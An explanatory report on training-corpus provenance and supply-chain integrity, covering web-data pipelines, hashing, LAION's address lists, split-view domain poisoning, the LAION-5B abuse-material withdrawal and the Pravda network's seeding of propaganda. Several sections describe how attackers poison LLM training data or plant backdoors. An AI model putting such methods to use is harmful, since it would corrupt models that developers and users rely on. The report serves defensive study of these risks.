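# Training Data Provenance and Supply-Chain Integrity for Large Corpora

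## How a training corpus is built and what it means to trust it

A training corpus is the body of text, code or images on which developers train an AI model. For a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text, the corpus contains trillions of words, much of it from the open web. Provenance is the record of where a piece of that data came from, when, and who handled it. It matters because a model's behaviour comes from its training data rather than from code that developers write line by line, so a person who can change the data may be able to change the behaviour.

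NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes data poisoning as a deliberate attack by someone who controls part of the training data, by inserting or modifying samples. The attacker may want to degrade the model, make it favour a particular product or claim, or plant a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular trigger, such as a word or phrase, is present. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes active poisoning from passive contamination, where bad material gets in unintentionally. According to the survey, a large corpus dilutes a planted trigger but is also too big to check entirely by hand. Dilution offers limited protection, since about 250 poisoned documents can be enough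 to plant a backdoor.

### From web page to training step

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the US non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is one of the most complete published accounts of a modern pipeline. It provides the counts at each stage, along with the data and the code. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer pipeline, for a model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Suppose an ordinary web page enters such a pipeline. It is a gardener's article on pruning apple trees, on a small site, with an advertisement at the side and a dozen readers' comments underneath.

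**Crawling.** A crawler is a program that fetches web pages and stores copies. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. A site's owner controls what the crawler receives and can rewrite an article the day before the crawler fetches it. If the owner lets the domain lapse, the next buyer gains the same control. Commenters can add text without owning the site, and their comments are generally part of the page itself. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) traced material from web pages into a corpus and found that advertisers have less opportunity to add text, because scripts load most adverts after the page arrives and Common Crawl stores the page without running the scripts.

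From then on, someone else holds the copy. Reflection AI took its 245 billion raw pages partly from Common Crawl and partly from third-party providers. Any archive, dataset host or vendor that holds a copy could alter it after the gardener published the page and before the developer received it.

Text extraction software strips out menus, formatting and page code and leaves plain text. For some crawls, Ettinger and colleagues used text that an earlier project, DCLM, had already extracted, which adds another party to the supply chain. Extraction can also damage text accidentally. Reflection AI wrote its own extractor because the open-source ones often corrupted or dropped mathematics and code.

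Graf and colleagues found that most comments remain after this step, and later stages treat them the same as the article around them. A record that the text came from the gardener's site is correct but misleading about any paragraph that a stranger wrote.

**Language and rule-based filtering.** The next programs apply simple tests. Ettinger and colleagues removed pages on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English. These tests cut the collection by 84.6%. The apple-tree article would probably pass because it is plain English prose of moderate length. Technical pages are more likely to fail. Reflection AI found that one widely used set of rules would have removed 80–88% of the technical web text it had chosen to keep. An employee, or whoever maintains the blocklist, can change what the rules let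 in. An outsider cannot, but can write text that satisfies the rules and, where the tools are public, test it beforehand.

**Quality scoring.** A quality classifier is a small model that scores documents, and developers use the scores to decide which to include in the corpus. Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs to distinguish examples of good text, including answers to questions and conversations with chatbots, from a sample of general web pages. The score therefore measures how closely a page resembles the good examples, whether or not the page is correct. Fluent bad advice on pruning plants might well score higher than clumsy good advice.

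Developers also disagree on what quality is. Reflection AI tested two popular classifiers on documents it had picked by hand, and they scored 0.65 and 0.52 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The classifier also has a supply chain of its own, since anyone able to alter its training examples could shift its scores. Graf and colleagues make the more basic point that these filters work on whole documents and were not designed to detect planted text. A false comment under a good article gets the same score as the article.

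**Deduplication.** The same text often appears many times on the web, so deduplication removes identical or nearly identical documents. Ettinger and colleagues first removed exact copies, then documents that differed only slightly, then long passages that recurred across the collection. From each cluster of near-copies, they kept the one the crawler had fetched most recently. This is a sensible way to keep text up to date, but if another site republishes the apple-tree article with one sentence changed, and the crawler fetches that copy later, the altered version may be kept instead of the original.

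The order of the stages varies. *OLMo* (2024), the report on the institute's first model of that name, lists quality filtering before deduplication, while in Olmo 3 quality scoring comes after deduplication. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual corpus, reports that deduplication usually comes last because it takes so much computing, but places it before filtering to show the true effect of each filter tested. How much planted text a stage removes therefore depends on which stages ran before it.

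**Mixing of sources.** Developers next combine web text with other material in chosen proportions. In Olmo 3, the web supplies 76% of the tokens, academic PDFs 14% and code from GitHub 7%. Some of the material is third-hand. Ettinger and colleagues took the mix's arXiv papers from a dataset called Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken them from another called RedPajama. A change made by either dataset's host would have passed into Olmo 3's training data.

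Mixing also determines how often the model is trained on each page. Upsampling means training on a source more often than its natural share of the data. Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers, then dropped the lowest tiers and repeated the best pages up to seven times. Reflection AI limited its English web text to about two repetitions. An apple-tree article in the top tier might therefore be repeated several times, along with anything planted in it.

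For Olmo 3 the web collection shrank as follows.

| Point in the pipeline | Web documents remaining |
|---|---|
| Pages from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and language filtering | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

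About one page in eighty made it through filtering. Most of the removed pages were duplicates, spam or pages in other languages, so the ratio doesn't show how likely a carefully written planted page is to get through.

**Tokenisation and training.** A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 152,000 entries in Reflection AI's case. The gardener's article becomes a few hundred or a few thousand numbers among trillions. Other software joins the numbers into long sequences. During training, the model predicts each next token in a sequence, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error.

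Only insiders have an obvious way to tamper with the data at this stage. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point to junior researchers and engineers, who have hands-on access to data curation and training systems but are less visible than senior executives. An insider can also read the filters and write text to get past them, whereas an outsider who poisons public pages cannot be sure that any of them will be used. Banerjee and Aarne think insiders matter even more in post-training, the later phase in which developers shape a model with smaller and mostly private datasets. Outsiders can still influence post-training in some ways, such as through the ratings they give a chatbot's answers.

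Reflection AI's engineers build the whole training sequence in advance, in exact order, and freeze it, which helps guard against late changes. Every span of tokens links to its source document, and a separate job checks those links and the proportions of the mix before training starts. The links are a form of lineage, the record of what happened to a piece of data inside the pipeline, from collection to training step. With good lineage, an investigator could trace a suspicious passage back to the apple-tree page. Whether the gardener or a commenter wrote it is a question of provenance, and text extraction may have erased the answer.

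### Hashes and digital signatures

In the narrow sense, data has integrity if it has not changed since a stated reference point, which a computer can check. Many official documents use the word more broadly. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, repeats an intelligence-community definition that begins with "the degree to which data can be trusted" and also covers provenance and lineage.

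A hash can show whether a file has changed. It is a short fingerprint computed from the file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. With the common method SHA-256, a file that contains only the word "hello" has a 64-character fingerprint beginning 2cf24dba. If the first letter is capitalized, the fingerprint begins 185f8db3 and bears no resemblance to the first. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one. Older methods such as MD5 are weaker. Researchers long ago learned to construct pairs of different files with the same MD5 hash, so it is a poor choice against a deliberate attacker, but it is fine for finding duplicate pages, which is how Reflection AI used it.

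A digital signature links a file to a person or an organisation. The signer uses a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. The NSA guidance recommends signatures on the original data and on every later revision, with each revision signed by whoever made it.

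Suppose an archive copies the apple-tree page on 1 March, posts the hash of the copy and signs the hash. A developer downloads the file in June and computes its hash. If a faulty disk has corrupted the file, or the company hosting it has added a sentence, the two hashes differ and the developer can reject the file. An intruder could replace both the file and the posted hash so that they match, but the signature check would fail because the intruder does not have the archive's private key.

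Now suppose somebody posted a misleading comment under the article on 27 February. The archive accurately copied the page, including the comment. The hash matches and the signature is valid, so the planted text passes the provenance checks.

The agencies that recommend integrity checks acknowledge their main limit. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued guidance on AI supply chains jointly with agencies from seven other countries, and updated it in March 2026. It recommends checksums, hashes and signatures, but adds that such a check "only verifies integrity against the source" and does not cover changes made before publication. That exception is very large for web data, because site owners and commenters can add or change content before any archive has computed a hash.

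### Unchanged, attributed, true

People who call data "verified" often conflate three questions: whether the bytes are unchanged, who supplied them, and whether the content is true or safe to train on. *Data Provenance*, a short guide from the US research organisation RAND, lists hashing, signatures, certificates and content analysis together as ways to validate a document, but these methods answer different questions. A hash can show that the bytes are unchanged, provided that the developer got the reference hash from a reliable place. A signature can show this too, and it helps establish who supplied the bytes by identifying the holder of a key. However, the key may belong to a company that only gathered the text, and a thief may have stolen it.

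Neither can be used to answer the third question. An honest supplier can unknowingly sign a file that contains a poisoned document, and an unsigned, anonymous page may give good advice on apple trees. The NSA guidance says that content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, do not by themselves let anyone determine whether the content is "true". Developers have to rely on filters, testing and human judgement, and NIST warns that poisoned data in a large corpus may be very difficult to find.

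Better records can move the reference point earlier. The Australian guidance describes methods, still in development, that would show every change to a dataset since its creation. If the archive had kept dated copies of the apple-tree page, a developer could see that the misleading comment appeared two days before the crawl and treat it with suspicion. But a record of changes doesn't help if the text was false when it was written.

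For each measure in the cases that follow, we therefore need to examine what it verifies, whom the developer has to trust for the check to mean anything, and what it leaves unverified. The signed hash of the apple-tree page verifies that the developer's file matches the archive's copy of 1 March. The developer has to trust the archive to have copied the page faithfully and kept its key secret. The check does not vet what people wrote on the page before that date.

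## LAION and datasets published as lists of web addresses

LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a German non-profit, released LAION-400M in 2021 and LAION-5B in 2022 as lists of web addresses with captions. They are among the largest public image datasets, but they don't include the images, so anyone who wants to train on the images has to download them from the websites that host them. Unlike the archive in the apple-tree example, which kept a copy of the page and signed its hash, LAION gave users no copies of the images and, at first, no hashes of them.

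The datasets help models learn how pictures relate to words. OpenAI had trained CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, on 400 million pairs that it never published, and LAION wanted a public equivalent. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built the larger list. Their software collected image addresses from Common Crawl's records, along with each image's alt text, the description that a web page supplies for people who cannot see the picture. It then downloaded the images, scored each pair with CLIP and dropped the poor matches, about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. Each of the 5.85 billion remaining entries has an address, a caption, the picture's dimensions and a few automatic scores, such as the probability of a watermark.

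### Why LAION released no images

Copyright was one reason LAION published addresses instead of images. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) offered the public 50 gigabytes of addresses and captions, but LAION kept a 10-terabyte version with small images for internal use "due to licensing issues". According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, the datasets are simply indexes to the internet, and LAION later discarded the photos it had downloaded for scoring. LAION relies on exceptions in EU and German copyright law that allow text and data mining for research. *LAION Roars*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggested that supplying links instead of images may protect LAION from copyright claims.

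Storage was another reason to publish links instead of images. A full download of LAION-5B is about 240 terabytes, and Schuhmann and colleagues gave size as their reason for not offering an archive. Hosting the images would also raise the question of liability, since an organisation that hosts billions of unexamined images distributes any illegal material among them. LAION says it has never distributed image content and is not responsible for what people find at the links.

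The format is still in use. LAION's *Open by default* lists a newer dataset with 1.3 billion video addresses.

### How two users end up with different data

Most people rebuild these datasets with img2dataset, a free program by Romain Beaumont, who also worked on LAION-5B. The program requests the file at each address on the list, resizes the picture, converts it to a standard format and stores it with its caption. According to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, LAION-400M takes about three and a half days to download, and LAION-5B takes a week on ten machines.

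Even on the same day, two users may not get the same images. By default, the program waits ten seconds for a file, does not retry failed downloads, and skips any image whose server sends an opt-out signal for AI training, but users can change all of these settings. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a rebuild of DataComp, another large address list, that had processed 372 million of 941 million addresses by April 2026. The most common reason for rejecting a downloaded image was that its shorter side measured less than 256 pixels, the minimum set by the project.

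Links die over time. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10% of the LAION-5B links it used were dead within roughly a year of the dataset's release. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports that 1.12 billion of DataComp-1B's 1.39 billion addresses were valid. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports downloading less than 90% of the DataComp images it needed, and its models came close to the reference results but didn't match them. The missing images may explain the gap, although the paper doesn't isolate their effect.

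A failed download can also be mistaken for a successful one. *Theia* (2026) describes a rebuild of Incidents1M, an image dataset that, like LAION's, was published as a list of web addresses. Some servers blocked automated downloads, and others could return an error page that a program would save as an image if it didn't check what it had downloaded. The target was exactly 100,000 intact images, so the software replaced each failure with another address from the 1.7 million remaining. This is a reasonable fix, but a second team running the same software a year later would probably get a different set of images.

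Files also change without being removed. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compared LAION-400M at its release with a copy downloaded in August 2022, and found 183 million modified images on 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains. The threshold for counting a change was low, so many of these changes were probably too small for a person to notice.

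Someone who buys a lapsed domain can serve a different picture at the old address. The caption stays the same because it is stored in LAION's list. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, since the curator saw one image and later users receive another. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, a similar list from the Korean company Kakao, for about $60 a year. Earlier experiments had found that this share was enough for some kinds of poisoning.

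Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had done this. They looked for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a Google dataset from 2018 for which they had the original files, the only clear case was a domain speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M they checked a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious, which leaves millions unchecked.

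### Checking each image against a hash

Carlini and colleagues proposed adding a hash to each entry. They considered the simplest remedy, distributing the images themselves, unrealistic for most such datasets, for the same reasons of cost, privacy and law. Under their proposal, the curator collects an image file x and publishes its hash H(x) next to the address and caption. A user's program later downloads a file x′ from that address, computes H(x′), and keeps the file only if the two hashes are equal. The program has to do this before resizing the image, because resizing changes the bytes. The user doesn't need to know who owns the domain or what an attacker intended.

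The check also rejects changes made by an honest owner. If the gardener moves the apple-tree site to a new hosting company that compresses photographs, the tree looks the same to a visitor, but the hash no longer matches. Cropping the picture or uploading a sharper version has the same effect. Comparing hashes doesn't show how large a change is, so the program rejects every altered image.

Strict hash checking can discard much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected 62% of the images that a user could still download and left a third of the original dataset. Nearly all of the 1.8 million rejected images were probably harmless, since Carlini and colleagues found little when they looked for hijacked domains in the same dataset.

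A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of how a picture looks, so it changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the file. Kakao released COYO-700M with perceptual hashes. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on them for security, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's.

#### What the maintainers did

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets in their study and suggested adding SHA-256 hashes. Six datasets now include them: CC3M, its larger successor CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that accounted for about three quarters of the download requests they had observed.

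But the option is off by default. The PyPI page recommends it to people who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good, so a user who has already lost a tenth of the dataset to dead links has a reason to leave it off. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each, only one script per dataset could check them. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

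The date of the hash matters too. According to the LAION-5B datasheet, LAION filtered the data between September 2021 and January 2022. The announcement of a cleaned version of the dataset dates the image hashes to early 2023 (LAION, 2024). Unless LAION computed the hashes from files saved at the time of collection, a matching hash shows only that an image has not changed since then. If somebody bought a domain and replaced its images in 2022, the replacements would still match the hashes.

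Accounts of the hashing method also differ. Carlini and colleagues list SHA-256, while LAION refers to MD5 and SHA-1. The known weakness of MD5 and SHA-1 makes little practical difference for split-view poisoning, because someone who buys a lapsed domain must match an existing hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. The weakness would matter more if an attacker owned the image before LAION hashed it.

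The user still has to trust whoever maintains the list, because that person could change an address, its caption and its hash together. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of entries, similar to existing logs for website security certificates, so that users could confirm they all received the same list. A signature on the whole list, a method covered later, would at least expose changes by anyone other than the signer.

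### The withdrawal and repair of LAION-5B

In December 2023, Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse of online services, reported finding many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) through LAION-5B (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). Developers had used parts of the dataset to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel combined exact and perceptual hashes with classifiers and searches for similar images, and outside organisations verified many of the newly suspected images. 404 Media reported a total of 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties had confirmed 1,008.

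LAION had tried to filter out illegal material before release, using CLIP to estimate what each image contained. It withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December and asked users to delete their copies or remove suspected material themselves. Checking hashes during download would not have excluded the illegal images, because they were already in the dataset when LAION computed the hashes.

The image hashes that LAION had computed in 2023 as a defence against poisoning did help with the cleaning. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which hold lists of hashes for known abuse material, gave LAION about 16 million hashes, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION compared these with its own hashes and deleted every matching entry from its list, so nobody there had to open a link or look at an image.

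The Canadian list matched 1,129 links, the British one 18 and Thiel's 1,714. LAION counts 2,236 links in all, fewer than the sum, presumably because some appeared on more than one list. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they led to private information about children.

LAION then removed about 65 million more entries that an automatic classifier had scored as very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. In August 2024, it released the resulting dataset, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion entries, along with a stricter version that excludes most pornography.

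The larger cut makes it safer to repair old copies. A laboratory that still has LAION-5B can compare it with the new list and delete every entry missing from the new one. Someone using the same comparison to find abuse material would get tens of millions of links, of which 2,236 are dangerous.

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on links to abuse material known to its partners, and thinks many of the links are dead. Calling it a strict upper bound seems too confident, because exact matching misses any copy that a website has resized or recompressed, even if the original is on every list. Small changes like these make the poisoning defence reject good images, but here they let abuse images stay in the dataset. Fewer entries matched Thiel's list than there were hashes on it, as one would expect if some files had changed between the two sets of hashes, though there may be other explanations.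 Exact matching also cannot find abuse images that nobody has identified.

LAION acknowledges that its old lists still circulate on file-sharing networks. It has no control over those copies or over images that people downloaded before the withdrawal. Models already trained on the data are even harder to deal with. According to Fortune (2023), Thiel urged platforms to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download.

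### Address lists compared with hosted snapshots

The alternative is to collect the data once and give everyone the same files. Common Crawl does this with its web archives, and the AI company Hugging Face does it with FineWeb, a text dataset made from those archives. Text takes up far less space than images, so hosting it is more practical.

| | List of addresses | Hosted snapshot |
|---|---|---|
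| Reproducibility | Each download may differ; hash checks prevent altered images but discard many good ones | Users get identical files for as long as the host keeps that version |
| Legal exposure | The publisher supplies links, and each user makes the copies | The host distributes copies of other people's work |
| Takedown | Deleting an image from its website removes it from later downloads | The host has to delete it and publish a changed version |
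| Compromise | An attacker can take over small shares through individual domains, or alter the list itself | An attacker who controls the host can reach every later user |

Reproducibility conflicts with takedown. In its datasheet, LAION advises people who want a picture removed to ask the website that hosts it, after which the picture disappears from the dataset automatically. These removals are also part of the link rot that researchers complain about. A host can keep a snapshot of the images stable only by continuing to distribute material that somebody may want removed. With either a list of addresses or a snapshot, nobody can recall copies that users already have.

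Freely licensed images avoid much of the legal problem. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) proposes a dataset of Creative Commons images, whose licences allow others to store and share them. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a hosted collection that replaces a removed image with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million. This keeps the dataset's size and general character stable, although two versions will differ. The host also pays for the downloads, whereas a list of addresses leaves that cost to the owners of the original websites, many of them public institutions. The main drawback is size, since Public Domain 12M has about 12 million images and LAION-5B has billions.

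A hosted snapshot has a larger single point of failure than a list of web addresses, but tampering is easier to detect. If an intruder altered a file on the host's servers, anyone with an earlier copy or its hash could find the difference. When the image at a web address changes and nobody has kept a hash, there is nothing to compare the new image with.

Buying a domain after the crawl doesn't affect people who use the snapshot, so an attacker has to act earlier, for instance by editing Wikipedia just before its scheduled copy is made. Text planted before the crawl is included in the snapshot, and Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted original version to check a page against.

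## Common Crawl and the choice of which websites enter a corpus

The contents of a corpus built from Common Crawl depend first on which websites Common Crawl visits. Graf and colleagues report that this small non-profit supplies every document in the FineWeb and DCLM corpora, and 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, the data collection behind Olmo 3. Web text makes up only 76% of the tokens in Olmo 3's final mix, presumably partly because academic papers are much longer than ordinary web pages. Common Crawl's choices therefore affect many models, including those of developers who have never run a crawler.

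The archive is large but far from complete. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, who calls the archive's share of the web "very, very small".

### How Common Crawl picks pages

Each crawl covers about three billion pages, according to Common Crawl. The crawler finds addresses in links on public pages and in sitemaps, files where a site lists its pages for crawlers. Sebastian Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, wrote in the project's mailing-list thread *Mixture of questions* (Stegrell, 2023) that Common Crawl then ranks domains by their position in the web's network of links. The rank determines how many addresses the crawler samples from each domain.

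The ranking uses harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a domain is to all the others. In the standard formula, a domain's score is the sum of 1/d over every other domain, where d is the fewest links needed to get from that domain to the one being scored. If ten domains link directly to the gardener's apple-tree site, they add 10 to its score. A hundred domains that are two links away add another 50.

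This makes it hard to gain a high rank by linking one's own sites together. If someone sets up 150 domains that all link to one another, and nobody else links to them, each scores only 149. A link from a well-connected site raises a score far more. Suppose 100 million domains can reach a popular news site in three links. They can reach any site it links to in four, so one link from the news site gives a newcomer a score of at least 25 million. The news site scores at least 33 million, and the newcomer may still rank well below it. Common Crawl publishes the scores every month and marketers already study them, so anyone trying to raise a site's rank can check whether their efforts are working.

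Site owners can opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl's crawler obeys the file and limits how fast it sends requests to any one server. Common Crawl says that both practices tend to make highly ranked domains underrepresented in its archive.

### Controls that corpus builders add

Links are a crude measure of reputation, since many widely linked sites are unreliable. The simplest extra control is a blocklist, a list of domains or addresses to exclude. Olmo 3's developers used one against spam and adult sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious example, for a model that the Latvian company Tilde trained on 34 European languages. Tilde's developers examined the 300 most frequent domains in each language and removed sources that were unsafe, unwanted or badly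 machine-translated. They also dropped sources with more than four subdomains, which were usually spam, and blocked Russian state outlets under EU sanctions along with a network of pro-Russian sites called Pravda. They regard compliance with the sanctions as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice.

The Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda after this. Bergmanis and colleagues sorted the text into 200 topic clusters and deleted those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. This probably also removed accurate Russian-language reporting on the war. The model's benchmarks cover grammar, comprehension, general knowledge and translation, so they don't show whether the filtering made its answers about the war more accurate.

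Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, measured how much a blocklist can miss. They collected 2,183 search results in nine languages for queries related to twenty pro-Kremlin narratives, and human readers judged whether each page supported the narrative. A blocklist merged from four public lists caught only 35% of the 388 supporting pages. Of the 251 it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary on the site of the German daily *taz*, a site that few people would put on a blocklist.

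More than half of the pages that the blocklist flagged did not support the narrative in question, though that matters less to someone who wants to exclude a propaganda outlet entirely. The readers also agreed only moderately with one another, and supporting a narrative is not the same as stating a falsehood. Still, a blocklist can't remove a claim that has spread beyond the outlets on the list. The best language model that Tonneau and colleagues tested did much better by reading the pages, although it still made many errors.

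With an allowlist, the builder names the permitted sources and excludes everything else. This suits corpora built only from known sources, but it would throw away most of a general web crawl. Neither Olmo 3 nor TildeOpen appears to use an allowlist for its general web text.

A reputation score is a less drastic option because it lets a builder give a doubtful domain less weight without excluding it. OpenAI used an early, indirect version for GPT-2 in 2019, when it collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, a measure of net approval on the site. Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages that accept comments without a login, but this remains a suggestion. The published descriptions of web filtering for Olmo 3 and TildeOpen don't appear to include a domain reputation score.

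They also do not appear to cap how much text a single domain can contribute, and documented caps are hard to find in published language-model pipelines generally. The nearest equivalent is probably Common Crawl's crawl budget, which limits the number of pages during collection.

#### What a per-domain cap can do

Suppose a hostile publisher has 40,000 pages, all of which would enter the corpus without a cap. The table shows how many remain under two possible caps.

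| Where the pages are | Cap of 1,000 pages per domain | Cap of 100 pages per domain |
|---|---|---|
| All on one domain | 1,000 | 100 |
| Spread evenly over 150 domains | 40,000 | 15,000 |

With 150 domains, the publisher has about 267 pages on each, so the higher cap removes nothing. The lower cap removes more than half of the publisher's pages, but it would also cut an honest reference site from 50,000 good articles to 100. An attack that needs only about 250 documents fits under the higher cap on a single domain.

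The result also depends on what counts as a domain. Common Crawl's link data groups subdomains under their registered domain, according to its *cc webgraph statistics*. If a corpus builder counted each subdomain separately, a publisher could get around the cap by creating as many subdomains as they liked. But when subdomains are grouped, thousands of unrelated writers on a blogging platform may have to share the allowance of one registered domain.

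### The Pravda network

The Pravda network has about 150 sites. It republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes no articles of its own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers. People now often call this tactic "LLM grooming".

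A chatbot can pick up Pravda's claims from pages it finds while searching the web to answer a question, or from pages in its training corpus. The developer can stop the first by blocking the domain in search, but that will not undo any influence the pages had on the model during training. Most of the argument about Pravda has been based on tests of chatbots that can search the web.

#### Effects through live search

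Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) conducted the best-known audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They counted 3.6 million Pravda articles in 2024 and tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers. According to The Decoder, they debunked the claims in 48% and were inconclusive in the rest.

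Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised the audit for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules, and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. Working from Manchester and Bern, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each one to allow for random variation. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

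The citations came almost entirely from narrow questions. Of the 34, 14 came from NewsGuard's questions and 20 from questions written to match obscure details in Pravda articles. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mainly poor ones. They argue that a network trying to exploit such gaps would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately.

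I don't think this rules out deliberate seeding, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps without looking for them.

Lawfare, a US publication on national security, attributes some chatbot failures to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. However, the small audit by Alyukov and colleagues is evidence mainly about effect, which is a separate question from intent.

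A much larger audit found that Pravda had little influence on live search but other Russian sources had a lot. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. Sources that a hostile state owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, compared with 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. Pravda accounted for only 1% of the citations of these sources, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions.

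These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't be the whole explanation either. The share of answers citing these sources did not rise before the election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way the assistants select sources.

Blocking sites in live search largely keeps them out of the results. The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit, tested a list of 191 excluded sites on Anthropic's Claude in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed between the two conditions, at 10 and 13, and the sample was too small to show whether the list affected agreement. The same claims may have been available on other sites.

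#### Effects through training

There is less evidence about training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site has a sitemap that lists its articles, which makes it easy to crawl. By contrast, many pages in Glassbridge, a pro-China network, load their text with scripts, so Common Crawl's copies of those pages don't contain the text.

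The 40,000 pages are about 0.001% of even a single crawl of three billion pages. Filtering and deduplication may remove many of them before training, particularly since Pravda republishes other people's text. However, the share could be much higher on a narrow subject that few other sites cover.

DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from Pravda because the open model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has a training cutoff of December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles appeared. DFRLab instead gave the model the openings of older articles and checked whether it could complete them. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state outlet RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. In the same test, the model did not reproduce text from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of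 the site's pages.

The RT result shows that propaganda can get through a major developer's filters, though the model might have learned the article from copies elsewhere. The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret, because Meta may have filtered out the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising the wording. DFRLab expects Pravda's pages to "almost certainly skew" future models, which is a stronger conclusion than these tests support.

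### Reputable sites that block crawlers

Pravda makes its pages easy to collect, but many reputable publishers are withdrawing theirs. For decades, websites let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent visitors back. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Crawlers Are Reshaping The Web, Threatening Quality Of Online Information* (2026) describes how AI tools often answer users' questions without sending them to the source. Publishers therefore have less reason to allow the copying.

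C4 is an older corpus that Google made from Common Crawl. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects figures showing that more than 28% of C4's most actively maintained and important sources became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. That percentage applies only to those sources, not to C4 as a whole. The paper also reports that by July 2025 more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers. This suggests that websites continued to restrict access, but it can't be used to update the 28% because it counts customers, many of whom may run small sites.

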